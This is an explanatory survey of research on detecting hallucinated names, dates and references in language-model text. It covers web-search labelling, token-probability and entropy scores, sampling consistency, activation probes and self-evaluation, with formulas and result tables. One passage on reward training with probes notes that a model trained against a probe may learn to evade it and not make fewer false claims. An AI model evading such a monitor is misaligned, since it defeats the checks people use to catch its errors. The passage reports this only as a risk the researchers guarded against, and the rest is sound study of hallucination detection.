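| Insufficient Information | Claude can't verify the entity with what it has found | Hallucinated |

The instructions tell Claude to ignore small technicalities, but to be sceptical of very specific or obscure claims and to choose "Insufficient Information" rather than guess.

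The human checker agreed with 42 of 50 labels (84%) but saw only entities that Claude had marked, so the test could not detect errors that Claude failed to mark.

The other test does cover them. It used reworded Wikipedia passages with planted errors, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotations. The pipeline caught 729 of the 904 errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities it marked in the unchanged text.

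Claude had left all 175 of the missed errors unmarked. It gave every planted error it did mark one of the two labels that count as hallucinated. It therefore missed errors because it did not select them for checking, and a longer search for each entity would not have prevented this. These errors count as correct text in the training data, though Obeso and colleagues gave unmarked tokens only a tenth of the weight of marked ones.

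Obeso and colleagues point out that the test may overstate how well the pipeline works, because facts from Wikipedia are easier to verify than most. The test also counts a planted error as caught even if Claude merely failed to confirm it.

### What to do with entities that nobody can confirm

Treating "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated makes the labels stricter but mislabels some true entities. Suppose Claude confirms 80 of 100 entities, refutes 10 and can't settle the other 10, half of which are true. Counting the unsettled ones as hallucinated gives 20 hallucinated entities, 5 of them mislabeled. Counting them as correct would miss 5 of the 15 real errors. Leaving them out would avoid both mistakes, but the test would then contain only the clearer cases, and detectors would probably look better than they are.

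Obeso and colleagues' choice is reasonable for a detector whose users would rather see a false alarm than miss an error. It is less suitable for measuring how often a model hallucinates, because it would give a rate of 20% instead of 15% in this example.

Wang, Du and colleagues likewise combine refuted and unconfirmed sentences in their main results, but they also report results for a checker that has to tell the two apart. With GPT-4o-mini, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each class) was 71% for two classes and 54% for three, compared with 50% and 33% for guessing.

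Although Claude was told to mark the shortest span, it also marked some whole clauses in which only a relation may be false. Half of the spans in one sample had at most five tokens, but one was "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". An editor who sees that clause flagged must still check whether the election never happened or only the year is wrong.

### What limits the accuracy of a search

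An external check can fail because the search doesn't find the right evidence or because the model misreads what it finds. Tests usually measure the two together. *FineVerify* (2026), a system that checks answers found by searching the web, offers a partial way to separate them. It labels each requirement of a question as supported, contradicted or not found. People who read the same evidence agreed with 114 of 118 verdicts by GPT-5-mini. This measures only how well the model reads, since the evidence may have been incomplete, and the paper describes verification over live web search as still challenging. The sample is small, but it suggests that recent models read evidence fairly well.

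Sources can also be wrong. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts that human checkers had marked as unsupported, and in one case Wikipedia contradicted itself about how many awards a film had brought its director. In seven cases the checkers had inferred an error because the relevant pages didn't mention the fact. For example, a model had listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the actress Julia Faye's films, but neither her page nor the film's mentioned the other. In three more cases the checkers were mistaken, typically because the fact was missing from the person's own page. One model had correctly put Zamfir Arbore on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*, but the fact appeared only on the newspaper's page.

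How much a failed search proves depends on how often the same search would miss a real entity. If a failed search counts as a flag, the formula for precision gives the answer. With b as the base rate and m as the share of real entities that the search misses, and assuming that it never finds a record of an invented one, the formula becomes

probability that an unfound entity is invented = b / (b + (1 − b) × m)

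A search might miss 2% of real details about well-known people. If 10% of the details being checked are invented, a detail that the search fails to find is then 85% likely to be invented. The search might miss 70% of real details about a local teacher or a minor official, which lowers that probability to 14%.

Models also invent more about obscure people, as ChatGPT's fall from 80% to 16% showed, so the base rate of invented details is higher for them. If half of the details about the teacher are invented, a failed search raises the probability that a given detail is invented only from 50% to 59%.

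## Do a model's probabilities and activations reveal which entities it invented?

A failed search is weak evidence that an obscure person doesn't exist, but a model's probabilities and activations can be checked for every name it writes, however obscure. The best detector that Obeso and colleagues built from these signals catches about 70% of the hallucinated entities in long texts while wrongly flagging 10% of the correct ones. However, the signals seem to measure how confident the model is, or how familiar a name is to it, and a model can be confident about a name it invented.

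Anyone who can use a model can ask it the same question several times and compare the answers, but reading its activations requires a copy of the model. Most of the experiments below therefore use open models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

### From token scores to an entity score

The simplest signal is the probability that the model gave to each token. Taking the negative logarithm turns a low probability into a high risk score:

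likelihood score = −log p(token | text so far)

With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.9 scores 0.11 and a token with probability 0.1 scores 2.30. Entropy instead measures how widely the model spread its probability over all the tokens it could have written:

entropy = −Σ p(v) log p(v), over every token v in the vocabulary

Entropy and the likelihood score can differ. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 whichever token the software picks, but the likelihood score is 0.11 for the likely token and 2.30 for the unlikely one.

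Most names and dates take several tokens, so a detector has to combine their scores. Take a date whose last three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, where the doubtful token holds the final digits of the year:

mean score = (0.11 + 0.11 + 2.30) / 3 = 0.84

maximum score = 2.30

A name whose three tokens each had a probability of 0.43 would have a mean negative log-probability of about 0.84, and so would a name with two near-certain tokens and one with a probability of 0.08. Averaging can therefore hide a single token the model was unsure of, while taking the maximum preserves it. However, the maximum tends to be higher for long names, because they have more chances to contain an unlikely token.

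### Five scores on the same biographies

Yeh and colleagues tested five token scores on the 157 biographies of HalluEntity, which contain 18,785 labelled units. ChatGPT wrote the biographies, but the probabilities came from 17 open models that processed the finished text. The experiment therefore measures how improbable one model's inventions are under another model, which isn't strictly self-evaluation. Each score for an entity is the average of its token scores.

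Two of the five scores are plain likelihood and entropy. The other three adjust the likelihood for context in different ways.

Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) tries to separate doubt about the facts from doubt about the wording. It takes the ten likeliest tokens at each position, and a second model decides which of them keep the meaning of the chosen token and which contradict it:

CCP score = −log [p(same meaning) / (p(same meaning) + p(contradiction))]

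If a model gives "film" a probability of 0.5, "movie" 0.4 and "play" 0.1, and it writes "film", the likelihood score is 0.69 but the CCP score is 0.11.

Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) multiplies each token's likelihood score by the token's importance, which it estimates by deleting the token and measuring how much the sentence's meaning changes. This works badly for some names. In one sentence, deleting either "Santa" or "Cruz" barely changed the measured meaning, so SAR gave both tokens little weight even though the place name was informative.

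Focus, the most elaborate of the five, scores only keywords, which a program picks by part of speech and entity type. All other words get zero. For a keyword,

Focus score = its own uncertainty + 0.9 × uncertainty passed on from earlier words

A keyword's score has two terms. The first is the word's own uncertainty, which combines its likelihood and entropy after a correction that raises the probability of words that are rare in ordinary documents. The second is an average of the scores of earlier words, weighted by how strongly the network draws on each of them when it processes the keyword.

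These are the results when Llama3-8B read the biographies. Precision and recall are at the threshold with the best F1 on the test labels.

| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Since 15% of the units are hallucinated, flagging units at random would be right 15% of the time. Plain likelihood is hardly better, at 18%. Focus is much better, but more than 60% of its flags are still wrong.

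The choice of model mattered less than the choice of score. Across the 17 models, AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.62 for likelihood and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Focus. Replacing Llama3-8B with the 70-billion-parameter version changed likelihood's AUROC by less than 0.01, and likelihood performed best with phi-2, the smallest model tested.

### Why correct names get flagged

A probability measures how predictable a token is, and a true statement can be unpredictable. After "He appeared in", a biography of an actor could name any of his films. If the model assigns a probability of 5% to each of twenty films he did appear in, all twenty are correct, but each has a likelihood score of 3.0, which is higher than the score of the doubtful digits in the example above. In one of the biographies, Focus highlighted "American" and "A Bronx Tale" although both were correct. Its correction for rare words doesn't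 solve this problem, since the probability may be split among several true continuations.

Towards the end of sentences, likelihood makes the opposite mistake and misses hallucinations. In HalluEntity, 9% of the first six words of a sentence are hallucinated, against 36% of the last six, yet likelihood assigns more risk to the start. This is probably because each probability depends on the text so far, including any errors in it. Once a model has wrongly written that a footballer joined a "Ukrainian club", the name of one becomes easy to predict. In a biography of the footballer Fernandinho, likelihood gave more risk to "Fernandinho began" than to the later words "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005". Focus did better here because it passes uncertainty forward from the earlier error. This can also make it flag correct words, and its false alarms increased towards the end of sentences.

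The dataset's loose definition of an entity also inflates Focus's score, because ignoring function words counts as a success. About 74% of the words in the biographies are not part of any named entity, so an AUROC of 0.78 probably overstates how well Focus separates real names from invented ones.

Obeso and colleagues tested this more directly by scoring only names, dates and similar details, taking the maximum over each span, and using probabilities from the model that wrote the text. On LongFact, perplexity (which ranks tokens exactly as likelihood does) reached an AUROC of 0.76 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.71 for Llama-3.3-70B. Any of those three changes, or the difference in texts, could explain why these scores are higher than 0.57.

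### Asking again and comparing the answers

Another way to measure uncertainty is to sample the model repeatedly. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, groups the samples by meaning before it measures how much they vary:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups:

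semantic entropy = −Σ p(group) log p(group)

p(group) is the share of samples in the group. DeepSeek-V3's three answers about Adam Kalai's birthday, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, form three groups of one, so the semantic entropy is log 3, or 1.10. Three answers of "3 July", "July 3rd" and "the third of July" would form a single group with an entropy of 0. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) explains that grouping by meaning fixes a fault of token entropy, which rises whenever a model can word the same correct answer in several ways.

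The method was designed for questions with one short answer. To apply it to an entity inside a long text, Obeso and colleagues cut the text just before the entity, had the model continue ten times, and grouped the continuations by meaning. For Llama-3.3-70B, this gave an AUROC of 0.71 on LongFact, no better than token entropy, compared with 0.81 on trivia questions. Part of the problem may be that, as with likelihood, many different continuations can be correct. Ten continuations of "His films include" could name ten real films, and the method would count them as ten different answers.

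SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, samples whole responses instead. It checks each sentence of the original response against the samples, on the theory that a model tends to repeat what it knows and vary what it invents. A sentence-level score doesn't show which name or date is wrong, though. Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, applied the same idea to single facts. A language model turns the response into triples such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure), then does the same for each sample. In the simplest version,

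hallucination score of a fact = 1 − (samples that contain the fact / all samples)

If nine of ten samples place Robert Smith in The Cure, the score is 0.1. Another version asks a language model whether each sample's text supports the fact, instead of extracting triples from the samples. Both versions treat a sample that omits a fact the same as one that contradicts it, so a true detail that the model mentions only occasionally gets a high score.

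On biographies written by GPT-3, the text version of FactSelfCheck reached an AUPRC of 0.93 for single facts. SelfCheckGPT reached 0.86 when its sentence scores were applied to the facts in each sentence, and random scores reached 0.66. Those biographies contain unusually many errors. On a second collection, the best version of FactSelfCheck reached an AUPRC of 0.49 for sentences, compared with 0.47 for SelfCheckGPT and about 0.22 for random scores. Finer detection helped more with corrections. When GPT-4o corrected the biographies without hints, 23% of the resulting sentences were factual. This rose to 25% when it was given a list of suspect sentences, and to 31% with a list of suspect facts. FactSelfCheck needs many extra calls to a language model because it compares every fact with every sample.

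### Inventions that the model repeats

Sampling cannot expose an error that appears in every sample. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied such errors in answers to trivia and science questions. The researchers called a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning. They tested detectors separately on these errors and on errors that varied between samples. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions.

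| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. If all samples give the same wrong answer, the entropy is close to zero, and no correct answer can score much lower. The other detectors' decline is more informative. Even the probe, which doesn't use samples, was worse at distinguishing repeated errors from correct answers.

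Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many errors that repeated across samples, or slightly more. Sampling misses the repeated errors, which therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models. Checking with a second model helps because models rarely share these errors. Llama-3.1-70B made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

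Popular misconceptions are an extreme case because they appear many times in a model's training data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. Wrong answers had slightly higher entropy on average than right ones, but the AUROC was only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes.

Most of this research used models that answer immediately, and many newer ones write out a chain of reasoning first. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of reasoning with two Qwen3 models that can run with it switched on or off. The measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem agree. If a model gives n wrong answers, and n_a of them are the particular answer a, then

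chance of agreement = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

If five of eight wrong answers are identical and the other three all differ, the chance that two picked at random match is 20/56, or 36%. Reasoning raised the average chance on all five sets of problems for both models. On one set of mathematics problems, the average rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger. The pattern also held in all nine comparisons that used only problems the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. The restriction matters because reasoning makes errors rarer, and the problems still answered wrongly might be ones with a tempting wrong answer.

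In the smaller model, a high token probability for the answer also predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on. Althoubi's tests cover mathematics and multiple-choice questions, not names in prose. If the same pattern holds for names, sampling would miss a larger share of those a reasoning model invents, though it would invent fewer.

### Training a probe on activations

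Probabilities and samples are outputs of the network, whereas a probe uses the activations inside it. Obeso and colleagues used labels based on web searches to train a linear probe that converts the activations at each token into a hallucination risk between 0 and 1.

Those labels cover whole spans, although in a span such as "born in 2002" perhaps only "02" is wrong. Training therefore minimises a loss with two parts:

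loss = (1 − ω) × Σ over tokens [weight × penalty(label, p)] + ω × Σ over spans [penalty(label, highest p in the span)]

If p is the probe's risk score, the penalty is −log p when the label is "hallucinated" and −log(1 − p) when it is "correct". Suppose a span labelled "hallucinated" contains the tokens "born", "in" and "20", which the probe scores at 0.1 each, and "02", which it scores at 0.9. The token loss penalises each of the three low scores by 2.30, as if the probe had missed three errors. The span loss uses only the highest score, for a penalty of 0.11. For a correct span, the highest score must be low, so every token must score low. The weight on the span loss, ω, rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe first learns from every token and later concentrates on the token that reveals the error.

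A second version adds low-rank adapters, small trainable changes to the layers that feed the probe. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B. HealthBench consists of medical questions that were not in the probes' training data.

| Method | LongFact, AUROC | LongFact, recall at 10% false positives | HealthBench, AUROC | Trivia, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.64 | 0.81 |
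| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the probes. They trained on thousands of labelled texts, while the other methods trained on none, and the labels for the long texts in the test came from the same pipeline as the training labels. Mathematics problems are a fairer test, because the probes hadn't trained on any and the labels came from known answers. The linear probe scored 0.86 on these problems for Llama-3.3-70B, against 0.79 for semantic entropy. For Llama-3.1-8B, both scored 0.85. Probes therefore seem to have a real advantage, but it is probably smaller than the one measured on long texts.

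The probes work on mathematics, which is surprising because they were trained only on entities. They may be detecting something more general, such as the model's confidence in what it is writing. Probes trained on long texts also worked well on trivia, with a loss of less than 0.05 in AUROC. Probes trained only on trivia were about 0.10 behind on long texts, so the cheaper trivia labels are a poor substitute for long-text labels.

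Adapters can damage the model they monitor. An adapter trained with the default settings lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a broad knowledge test from 70.9% to 67.4%, and GPT-4.1 rated the altered model's answers better than the original's in only 34% of comparisons. Obeso and colleagues fixed this by adding a training penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities. With that penalty, the altered model won 53% of comparisons and its knowledge score recovered, while the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.890. A linear probe avoids the problem because it leaves the model unchanged.

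### Reading another model's text

A probe trained on one model can check text written by another. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on five models and tested each probe on the other models' outputs by passing the finished text through the probe's own model. AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on the model's own text. Probes on larger models did better, and text from smaller models was easier to check.

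When Llama processes a biography written by Mistral, Llama's activations depend only on the text and what Llama has learned about the subject. They contain no trace of how Mistral chose the words. A probe that works almost as well in this setting therefore can't depend mainly on an internal signal that the model that wrote the text was making things up.

If a model has firmly learned something false, its activations when it rereads its own error will probably resemble those for a familiar fact. A second model often hasn't learned the same falsehood, so its activations can add information. Tan and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. When Qwen2.5-7B was the writer, two larger models each worked better as the reader than the writer itself, and combining the writer with a larger model from a different family worked best. However, the second model has to process the whole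 text, while a probe on the writer adds almost no computation.

### What happens when a probe runs live

A probe scores each token as the model generates it, so software can stop a risky answer before the user sees it. In their SimpleQA experiment, Obeso and colleagues stopped an answer whenever any token scored above 0.5. All five models they tested gave far fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. The table shows answers per 100 questions, calculated from their results.

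| Model | Right answers without the probe | Right answers with it | Wrong answers without the probe | Wrong answers with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.2 | 9.6 | 54.9 | 9.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.5 | 2.9 | 24.0 | 4.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4 | 2.1 | 54.4 | 7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.4 | 1.3 | 75.0 | 9.9 |

The probe thus kept about 45 wrong answers and about 12 right ones from users of Llama-3.3-70B. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. A lawyer would probably accept it, but someone playing a quiz might not. Obeso and colleagues consider losing about half the correct answers impractical where users expect a system to be both accurate and helpful.

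Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, extended the approach with Gemma-3-12B. One probe finds entities as the model writes, and a second estimates the risk that each is hallucinated. If the risk is above 0.7, the model has to decide whether to keep, retract or correct what it wrote. The second probe had an AUROC of 0.94 in validation, where it received the exact spans marked by the annotating model. In live use, it received the first probe's spans instead, and read the activations of a model changed by further training. It then caught 56% of the hallucinated entities, and 85% of its flags were right. Finding where an entity starts and ends is part of the difficulty of detection, but most tests don't measure it because they supply the spans.

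Prasad and colleagues also used probes to train the model. Two more probes scored whether a retraction or correction had dealt with the error, and reinforcement learning rewarded the model for high scores. The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, as measured by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also supplied the training labels. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the model inventing less in the first place, while 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the text more careful, and 13 from the corrections themselves. Scoring with probes cost roughly a ninetieth as much as scoring with Gemini and web search would have.

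A model trained against a probe may learn to evade it instead of making fewer false claims. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues computed the rewards from a frozen copy of the original model. They found no sign of evasion and no drop in the number of claims per text, though they say longer training could change this.

Thresholds are another weak point in live use. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) tested detectors on Gemma-4-26B and OLMoE, models that send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. The classifier type with the best AUROC lost much of its F1 on Gemma because its threshold didn't suit other datasets. Another detector had an F1 of zero on one set of questions for both models, although its scores were still informative. A probe therefore needs a threshold set on labelled examples of the text it will monitor.

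### Features for known and unknown names

A probe can show that activations contain information about hallucination, but not what that information is. It may be whether the model recognises a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this signal in Gemma 2 using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. These features often have recognisable meanings.

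They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". An entity was known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. Ferrando and colleagues left out the cases in between. For each feature they then computed

separation score = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

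They reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown entities. The best features worked for all four kinds of entity. One responded to the real titles "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

To test whether the model uses these features, Ferrando and colleagues altered them and asked 100 questions about unknown entities of each kind. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model decline to answer almost every time. Strengthening the "known" feature made it decline less often for three of the four kinds. When asked about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, the unaltered model responded that it had no access to such details. With the "known" feature strengthened, it gave a birth date of 1 August 1994. The "unknown" feature also weakened the parts of the network that normally retrieve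 facts about a name. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger model.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a comparable mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in the experiments with the invented name Michael Batkin. Two teams, using different methods on models from different companies, have thus confirmed such a mechanism by intervening in the network, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between activations and errors.

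Later work has looked for features tied to particular kinds of error. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports some that respond when a model substitutes a wrong number and others that respond when it replaces one entity with another. These are closer to what a detector needs, because it has to judge the names and dates in an answer, while the experiments on known entities concern names in a question. If a model writes that Jon Fosse won the Nobel Prize in 2021, it may recognise Fosse, and a detector that relied only on recognition would then miss the wrong year.

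## Can the model simply be asked whether an entity is real?

After a model has named a paper or given a date, a user or a program can ask the same model whether the paper exists or the date is right. This takes one more call to the model and needs no registry, search, training data or access to the model's activations. It works moderately well on short answers and poorly on sentences from long texts.

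### Four ways to ask

The simplest question asks for a yes or no, as when Spracklen and colleagues asked models whether a package name was valid. A single verdict gives only two possible scores, so there is no threshold to adjust. If the model flags a share r of the hallucinated entities and a share f of the correct ones, counting ties as half gives

AUROC = (1 + r − f) / 2

A recall of 80% at a false positive rate of 10% therefore gives an AUROC of 0.85. An editor who needs a false positive rate of at most 1% can't reach that by moving a threshold and has to try another prompt.

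The probability a model assigns to "true" gives a finer score than a true-or-false verdict. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question, then showed it the question again with its own answer and asked whether that answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)".

Their models are long obsolete, but some of the findings are still useful for writing such prompts. Without worked examples, P(True) was close to 50% for typical answers and poorly calibrated. Putting twenty examples in the prompt made it fairly well calibrated, but did less to help it separate right answers from wrong ones. The models also judged short answers better when the prompt listed five answers they had sampled for the same question. In one illustration, the question is "Who was the third president of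 the United States?" and the list has Thomas Jefferson twice and three other presidents once each. The repetition is a hint, so this version combines asking the model with sampling.

Training a model to be a helpful assistant distorted its probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected them by raising the temperature to 2.5. This divides the log-odds between two options by 2.5, so a probability of 99% becomes 86%. This kind of rescaling improves calibration but not AUROC.

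When the researchers replaced an option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", even their largest model chose it too rarely. Asking a model which of three people wrote a paper, with "none of them" as a fourth option, may therefore be a poor way to detect an invented paper.

A third way is to ask the model to state its confidence, for example as a number from 0 to 1. This works even when the provider hides the model's token probabilities. A fourth way is to split the answer into claims and ask the model to rate each one.

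### Turning the replies into risk scores

Li and colleagues implement two of these methods in OpenHalDet, their benchmark for detectors that judge whole responses. Their program shows the model the task and its own answer. One prompt requests a single number between 0.0 and 1.0 for its confidence that the answer is completely correct. The other tells the model to grade the answer like a strict teacher and end with "Correct" or "Incorrect". If c is the stated confidence, then

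risk from stated confidence = 1 − c

risk from self-evaluation = 1 − P(True)

A stated confidence of 0.9 becomes a risk of 0.1. When token probabilities are unavailable, the program uses the verdict alone, assigning a risk of 0 to "Correct" and 1 to "Incorrect".

Extracting a score from a reply takes some guesswork. The program looks for a number near words such as "confidence" or "score" and converts percentages and marks out of ten to a 0-to-1 scale. If it finds no number, it assigns 0.5, so a reply that doesn't follow the instructions counts as moderate doubt.

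The table gives AUROC for two of the models, averaged over data sets where a task has several.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B: stated confidence | Llama-3.1-8B: self-evaluation | Qwen3-14B: stated confidence | Qwen3-14B: self-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Summaries | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
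| Mathematics | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Choosing software tools | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Reading tests in many languages | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Self-evaluation did better than stated confidence in nine of the twelve comparisons. One reason may be that a probability can take any value, while stated figures tend to fall on a few round numbers, which produces many ties. But self-evaluation was erratic. Qwen3-14B's AUROC was 0.82 on mathematics and only 0.54 on answers from retrieved documents, so a developer has to test the method on the task at hand. Li and colleagues conclude that self-reported confidence is poorly aligned with truth.

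### Asking about one sentence in a long answer

Obeso and colleagues tested self-evaluation on long texts as well as trivia, using Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. The model writes its full answer. In the next turn, a program quotes one sentence from that answer and asks the model whether the sentence contains a hallucination, yes or no. The earlier conversation stays in the prompt because a sentence such as "He won it two years later" can't be judged alone.

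They asked about sentences because this worked much better than asking about single entity spans. It is also more realistic, since a user doesn't know in advance which spans need checking. But their labels were for spans, so they had to decide what counts as a hallucinated sentence. They kept only sentences whose labelled spans were all supported or all hallucinated, and discarded the rest, including sentences with no labelled spans.

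A sentence that gives a person's date of birth correctly but their birthplace incorrectly contains a hallucination, though half of its details are true. Obeso and colleagues also wanted to fine-tune models on these sentences, and a half-true sentence labeled "yes" is a confusing training example. Leaving out mixed sentences gives cleaner labels, but it probably makes the test easier than ordinary text, where true and false details often occur together.

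Even on this easier material, self-evaluation did poorly on sentences from long answers, with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia answers. The larger model did substantially better than the smaller one.

The two tests differ in more than length. The trivia test left out questions that the model got right only some of the time, and mistakes in the web-search labels for the long texts probably pull the measured AUROC towards 0.5. The real drop in self-evaluation performance on long texts may therefore be somewhat smaller than the measured drop.

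Obeso and colleagues tried many prompts and reported the best. They also fine-tuned the models on 10,000 sentences to give the right verdict, but this improved the results only marginally, which suggests that the wording of the question was not the main problem. They acknowledge that fuller guidelines, or training examples that include written reasoning, might help more. Neither Llama model reasons at length before it answers, so a reasoning model from 2026 could well do better.

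### Asking who wrote the paper

*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) checks for invented books and papers the way an interviewer might check a witness's story, by asking for details on separate occasions and comparing the answers.

"Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?" asked six models for five existing references on each of 200 computer science topics, which gave 1,000 titles per model. The study counted a title as real if a Bing search for its exact wording returned any results. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99. By this measure, 46.8% of GPT-4's titles were invented, as were 59.6% of ChatGPT's and 76.7% of those from one version of Llama 2.

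The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles in two ways. The direct method asks whether the paper exists, ten times over:

direct score = number of "yes" answers / 10

Of the three wordings tried, one asks only whether the reference exists, another adds that a language model produced it, and a third also shows other references for comparison.

The indirect method never asks whether the paper exists:

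1. In three separate sessions, ask the model who wrote the paper.
2. Show the model two of the resulting author lists and ask how much they overlap, from 0% to 100%.
3. Average the overlap across the comparisons.

In one example, a model attributed "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" to Mark Braverman and three others in one session, and to Ran Gelles and two others in the next. The two lists have no names in common, which suggests that the title is invented. The sessions have to be separate because a model that can see its first answer is likely to repeat it.

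For GPT-4, the direct and indirect methods did about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.887 for the plainest direct question and 0.878 for the indirect method. The indirect method was better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. For every model, averaging the direct and indirect scores gave the best result. None of the methods worked well on the smaller Llama 2 models or GPT-3.

A model can give consistent answers about a book that doesn't exist. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors in all three sessions. They wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*. Direct questions tended to miss another kind of invented title, one that sounds plausible, such as the title of a survey of a well-known field. The indirect method also raises false alarms, because a model may remember a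 real paper's title but not its authors.

Both methods measure how familiar a title is to the model, so both will probably fail to identify real papers published after the model was trained. If a model finds such a paper with a search tool and cites it correctly, the same model without the tool may well classify the paper as invented.

These results are from 2023, when GPT-4 invented about half of the titles it produced. Later models invent fewer references, but those they still invent may be more plausible and so harder to detect, in which case an AUROC of 0.88 would be too optimistic today. Agrawal and colleagues describe their methods as only partly reliable and impractically expensive, and acknowledge that a publication index would detect invented references more accurately. They wanted to find out whether models have information about their own inventions that they don't use when writing,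 and for GPT-4 the answer was largely yes.

### Rating each fact separately

One confidence figure for a whole sentence doesn't show which of its facts is doubtful. Kale and Alfeo (2025), in *Lie to Me*, therefore have the model turn its response into a knowledge graph and judge each triple of subject, relation and object. They tested two versions:

- **Self-confidence.** The model states its confidence in each triple, from 0 to 1.
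- **Self-questioning.** The model writes a question that would test the triple, answers the question, and rates how well its answer agrees with the triple.

The score for the response is the average over its n triples:

confidence in response = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

They also added triples to SelfCheckGPT, the older method that compares a response with further samples. The two test sets were SimpleQA answers, half of them right, and 501 sentences of biography, about half of them false. The table shows F1 with and without triples.

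| Test and method | GPT-4o: before, after | Gemini 2.5 Flash: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, self-questioning | 0.51, 0.60 | 0.49, 0.59 |
| SimpleQA, self-confidence | 0.57, 0.63 | 0.57, 0.59 |
| Biographies, self-questioning | 0.71, 0.81 | 0.63, 0.73 |
| Biographies, self-confidence | 0.81, 0.87 | 0.79, 0.85 |
| Biographies, SelfCheckGPT | 0.69, 0.76 | 0.68, 0.74 |

Kale and Alfeo report relative gains in F1 of up to 20.4%. The largest gain was for Gemini's self-questioning on SimpleQA, where F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.59. F1 improved in all ten comparisons, so triples seem to help.

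The final scores on SimpleQA are still low. On a set where half of the answers are wrong, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is therefore 0.67, higher than any SimpleQA score in the table. The published scores are supposed to be for the best threshold, so either the search never tried a threshold that flags everything or the researchers computed F1 differently. AUPRC is also low. For Gemini's self-questioning, it rose from 0.50, the level of guessing on balanced data, to 0.62.

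The better results on biographies may not tell us much about self-evaluation. Kale and Alfeo describe these sentences as GPT-4o output, but they also say that an annotator inserted false sentences into Wikipedia paragraphs or changed true ones. If the sentences were made that way, the models were mostly judging human-written text with planted errors. Gemini can't have written the sentences under either description. A planted error is probably easier for a model to spot than one of its own, since the model may never have treated the planted claim as true.

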